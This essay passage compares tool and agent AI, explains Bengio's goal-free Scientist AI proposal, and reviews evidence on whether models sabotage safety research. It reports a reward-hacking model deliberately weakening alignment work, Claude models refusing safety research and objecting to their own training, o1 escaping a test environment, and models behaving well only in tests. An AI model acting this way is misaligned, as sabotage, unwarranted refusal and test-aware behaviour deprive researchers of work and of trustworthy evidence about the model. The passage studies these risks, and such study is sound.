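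Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent, because an AI learns more when it can choose what to look at. Suppose a drug is harmful above some dose between 0 and 1, and an AI has to find that dose to within a thousandth. If it learns from doses that other people happened to test, it needs roughly 1,000 results. If it picks each dose itself, it can halve the remaining range each time by testing the middle, so it needs about 10. In general, for an error of ε, the number of results needed falls from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε).

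He added a short proof that agents can't perform worse than tools. An agent that only communicates is a tool, so a good enough agent can behave like one where actions don't help and do better where they do. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also covers only performance, not whether it is safe to give an AI the power to act.

Many of Gwern's examples of action also happen entirely inside a computer. A neural network may choose which part of an image to examine, or how long to work on a question, and still leave every outside decision to people. These examples show that a good tool has to make choices, and Karnofsky could have accepted that point. Gwern's argument is stronger where learning requires experiments, because an AI limited to answering questions couldn't have tested and revised its ideas as Chen and colleagues' agents did.

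*Tools want to become agents* makes another short argument, about a tool whose owner asks it for the best plan to reach a goal. The plan has to make good use of the owner's resources, including the AI itself, which may be far more capable than anything else the owner has. The best plan may therefore be to put the AI in charge, and the tool can recommend this without wanting power. If a hospital asks how to cut waiting times, and letting the AI run the appointments would cut them most, an honest tool will recommend that first. The hospital can refuse, but it will have to turn down the same good advice repeatedly.

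Not everyone expected agents to outcompete other kinds of AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) criticised studies of superintelligence for usually assuming a single rational mind with a goal, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He instead described a collection of AI services. Gwern summarises him as arguing that AI for narrow tasks will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

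### What people built

In 2023, eleven years after Karnofsky's post, participants in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* tried to decide who had been right. One thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because models like GPT-4 were more general than the tool camp had predicted but "extremely non-agentic". Testers had to coax GPT-4 into steps that a system with even basic agency would have taken unprompted. Another participant thought AI was clearly heading towards agents. He said he would be very wrong if, in five years, the most general systems were still basically autocomplete and couldn't take long series of actions without people, even though nobody had coordinated to prevent agents from being built.

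He turned out to be right well before the five years were up. Today's automated researchers write code, run experiments, use tools and start other agents, so they are agents by Karnofsky's definition. In 2026, some agents did things their developers had not authorised.

The order in which developers built language models favours Gwern's economic argument over his argument about intelligence. They first gave the models most of their knowledge by training them to predict a fixed collection of text, which produced something fairly close to a tool. They then trained the models to act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies want agents because their customers do. It also argues that engineers can't keep an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training it to succeed at harder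 problems makes it more persistent. For example, OpenAI's o1 once got out of its test environment to repair a broken test.

Karnofsky was partly right. AI is already useful to people though no one has built a superintelligence, and they can still ask a model for a plan and carry it out themselves. But his claim that a tool wouldn't mislead anyone relied on being able to see how it worked, and the inner workings of modern models are hard to understand. AI hasn't made friendliness theory irrelevant either, since researchers have hardly used AI for theoretical work.

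### The oracle returns as a scientist

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks AI can be useful without being an agent, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, which would explain the world without acting in it. Scientist AI is a kind of oracle, but the proposal gives a more detailed account of why it should have no goals.

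A Scientist AI has two parts. One generates theories that might explain the available data and estimates how likely each theory is. The other answers questions by combining the theories:

*P*(answer | question, data) = sum over all theories of *P*(theory | data) × *P*(answer | question, theory)

Suppose a company asks for the probability that a new automated researcher will hide bad results if it works unsupervised. On one theory, the good character it showed in tests is stable, and the probability is 0.1%. On another, it behaves well only because it recognises tests, and the probability is 50%. If the data make the first theory nine times as likely as the second, the Scientist AI should answer

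0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

A system that used only the theory it rated most likely would have answered 0.1%. But the method works only if the system generates the second theory. Otherwise it will report 0.1% with great confidence, just as human reviewers might if they all shared the same false assumption.

A model that only predicts text can estimate what a document about alignment would contain, but not whether the document is right. Bengio's team wants to remove this limit. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement by LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop the idea, explains that the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If a politician writes that a bridge is safe, the system considers possible explanations for the statement, such as that the bridge is safe or that the politician wants votes. Users could then ask for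 the probability that the bridge is safe, not only what politicians say about it.

### Why it is meant to have no goals

Bengio's team offers several reasons to expect that a Scientist AI would have no hidden aims:

- Its training objective doesn't depend on how it interacts with the real world, so it never earns a reward by causing something to happen.
- The objective has only one best solution, which is the correct set of probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to it, whereas they cite evidence that more training can make current systems more deceptive.
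- It has no lasting memory in which a plan could develop from one question to the next.
- People can ask it what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or doesn't affect anything, which rules out self-confirming predictions.

Armstrong tried to remove an oracle's motive for manipulation by rewarding only answers that nobody read. Bengio's team tries to remove that motive for every answer. LawZero calls the property *consequence invariance*, meaning that training gives the system no incentive to influence what happens after it makes a prediction. This is close to what Rubi and Johannes called consequence-blindness, which they thought unlikely to arise by default. Their doubts about predicting a world without oracles also apply to this approach.

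*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team under Bengio, gives a mathematical argument that the property leads to safety. According to LawZero, the paper shows that under certain conditions developers are extremely unlikely to build a dangerous system by accident. To do serious harm, the system would have to coordinate its dishonesty across many separate answers, and nothing in its training pushes it to do that.

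The risk of disaster depends on whether the errors are coordinated. Suppose a disaster requires twenty misleading answers, and each answer has an independent 10% chance of being misleading in the required way. The chance that all twenty are misleading in that way is 1 in 10^20. But if a single flaw could affect all twenty at once, the chance of disaster is roughly the chance of that flaw. So the argument depends on the claim that training doesn't push the errors in a common direction.

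### How it would help to build safe AI

Bengio and colleagues list three uses for a Scientist AI. It could speed up ordinary science, check the actions of agents, and help researchers build superintelligent AI more safely. They consider it particularly dangerous to use agents for the third purpose. Bostrom suggested essentially the same use in 2005.

They also have an answer to Gwern's point about experiments. A system that gives probabilities can help people choose experiments without having goals of its own. Suppose two theories about why a model lies are equally likely, and researchers can test one of two changes in training. Under both theories, the first change has a 70% chance of stopping the lying, so trying it will teach researchers nothing about which theory is right. The second has a 90% chance under one theory and 10% under the other, so the result will leave one theory nine times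 as likely as the other. Researchers should test the second change, which yields about half a bit of information about the theories. A program can do this calculation from the system's answers.

Someone still has to run the experiment, and people work slowly. If agents run it instead, the Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail. An agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the action goes ahead only if that probability is below a limit set by people. A 1% limit would stop the automated researcher in the earlier example from working unsupervised, because its estimated risk was 5%. The Scientist AI could also check its own output and withhold predictions that would cause harm if people read them, such as one that might swing an election.

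The guardrail needs an account of what counts as harm. It doesn't need a formula for friendliness, because it only has to recognise bad outcomes, and it can learn what people consider bad from their writing. But an agent that proposes millions of actions may eventually find one that is harmful in a way the guardrail doesn't recognise.

### From a proof to a working system

The 2025 proposal's safety guarantee assumes that the system finds the one best solution to its training objective. Developers have limited computing power and use neural networks that only approximate that solution. Christiano's complaint about the 2019 oracles also applies here, because a proof about the ideal solution doesn't show what training will produce.

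Developers may also find it hard to teach a system the difference between a claim and the truth where it matters most. They can label many statements as true or false, such as arithmetic or the results of old experiments, but not "this superintelligence has no hidden aims". The system has to extend the distinction from cases people can check to cases they can't, and people hope automated alignment researchers will do the same.

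A perfectly honest answer can also be dangerous if someone acts on it, as Wilson warned in 2005. A programmer could even connect a Scientist AI to a short loop that queries it for the action most likely to achieve some goal, performs that action, and repeats. The combined system would be an agent, even though the Scientist AI itself has no goals. LawZero's design puts actions such as searches in separate code that people can inspect, with a guardrail around it, but other users don't have to keep the guardrail. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio accepts that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands, and also wants strong governance.

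Funding is also uncertain. Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so it would have to keep up with the most capable agents. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. They planned to begin with open-source models, show that the method worked, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models. Infobae notes that most of the leading companies still prefer agents because agents promise quicker profits and lower costs.

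Bengio told Fortune, in the interview that Infobae summarises, that he had been desperate three years earlier but was now convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals. However, LawZero announced a mathematical framework in July 2026, not a working Scientist AI. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he called for companies to stop developing ever more capable systems. Stopping would also give a slower and safer design time to catch up.

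### Do models sabotage safety research?

For now, alignment researchers mostly use agents from companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. If those agents had hidden aims, they could spoil research meant to make future agents safe.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment that produced such a model. They further trained a text-predicting model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on real tasks where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as reasoning about harmful goals and cooperating with fictional attackers.

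The researchers then asked the model to do alignment research by working on the code of their own project and helping to build a detector for this kind of cheating. In 12% of attempts, it deliberately tried to weaken the work. The detectors it built were 65% as effective as those from a model that hadn't learned to cheat.

This doesn't show how often released models sabotage research, because the researchers taught this model about cheating and picked tasks that allowed it. But it makes ordinary cheating more worrying. Chen and colleagues' agents did little damage by cheating, but developers who mistakenly reward such behaviour during training may get a model that is worse in other ways too.

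Training on human ratings only partly fixed the model. It then behaved well in ordinary conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so testing it only by chatting would have missed the problem. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It cheated as much as before, but the other bad behaviour mostly didn't appear. This is probably because a model learns to act like a bad character only when its cheating goes against its instructions.

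The sabotage in this experiment consisted of writing bad code, which a chatbot with no tools or an oracle in a box could also have printed for researchers to run. Limiting an AI to answering questions reduces the harm it can do directly, but it doesn't protect people who rely on its answers if it has a hidden aim. Karnofsky and Bengio both understood this, so they wanted a system without goals, not merely one without access to the outside world.

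The UK's AI Security Institute looked for sabotage in models that nobody had deliberately trained to cheat. It had four models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, work as coding assistants on safety research in a simulated AI company. The testers varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, how independently the model worked, and whether the research might lead to the model's replacement. They found no confirmed case of sabotage.

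They did find that the two Claude models often refused to help with safety research. In some cases the model objected to the direction of the research or to being involved in its own training. An open refusal is much safer than secret sabotage because the researchers know about it and can do the work another way. But a company that relies on automated researchers can't make its next model safe if the current one keeps refusing the work.

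The lack of sabotage is encouraging but limited evidence. If testers see no sabotage in 300 trials, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%, by the same calculation as for an oracle's wrong answers. One percent of the agents working at once at Anthropic in August would be about 300. The two Claude models could also tell tests from real work when the testers asked them to, so a model with a hidden aim might behave well only in tests.
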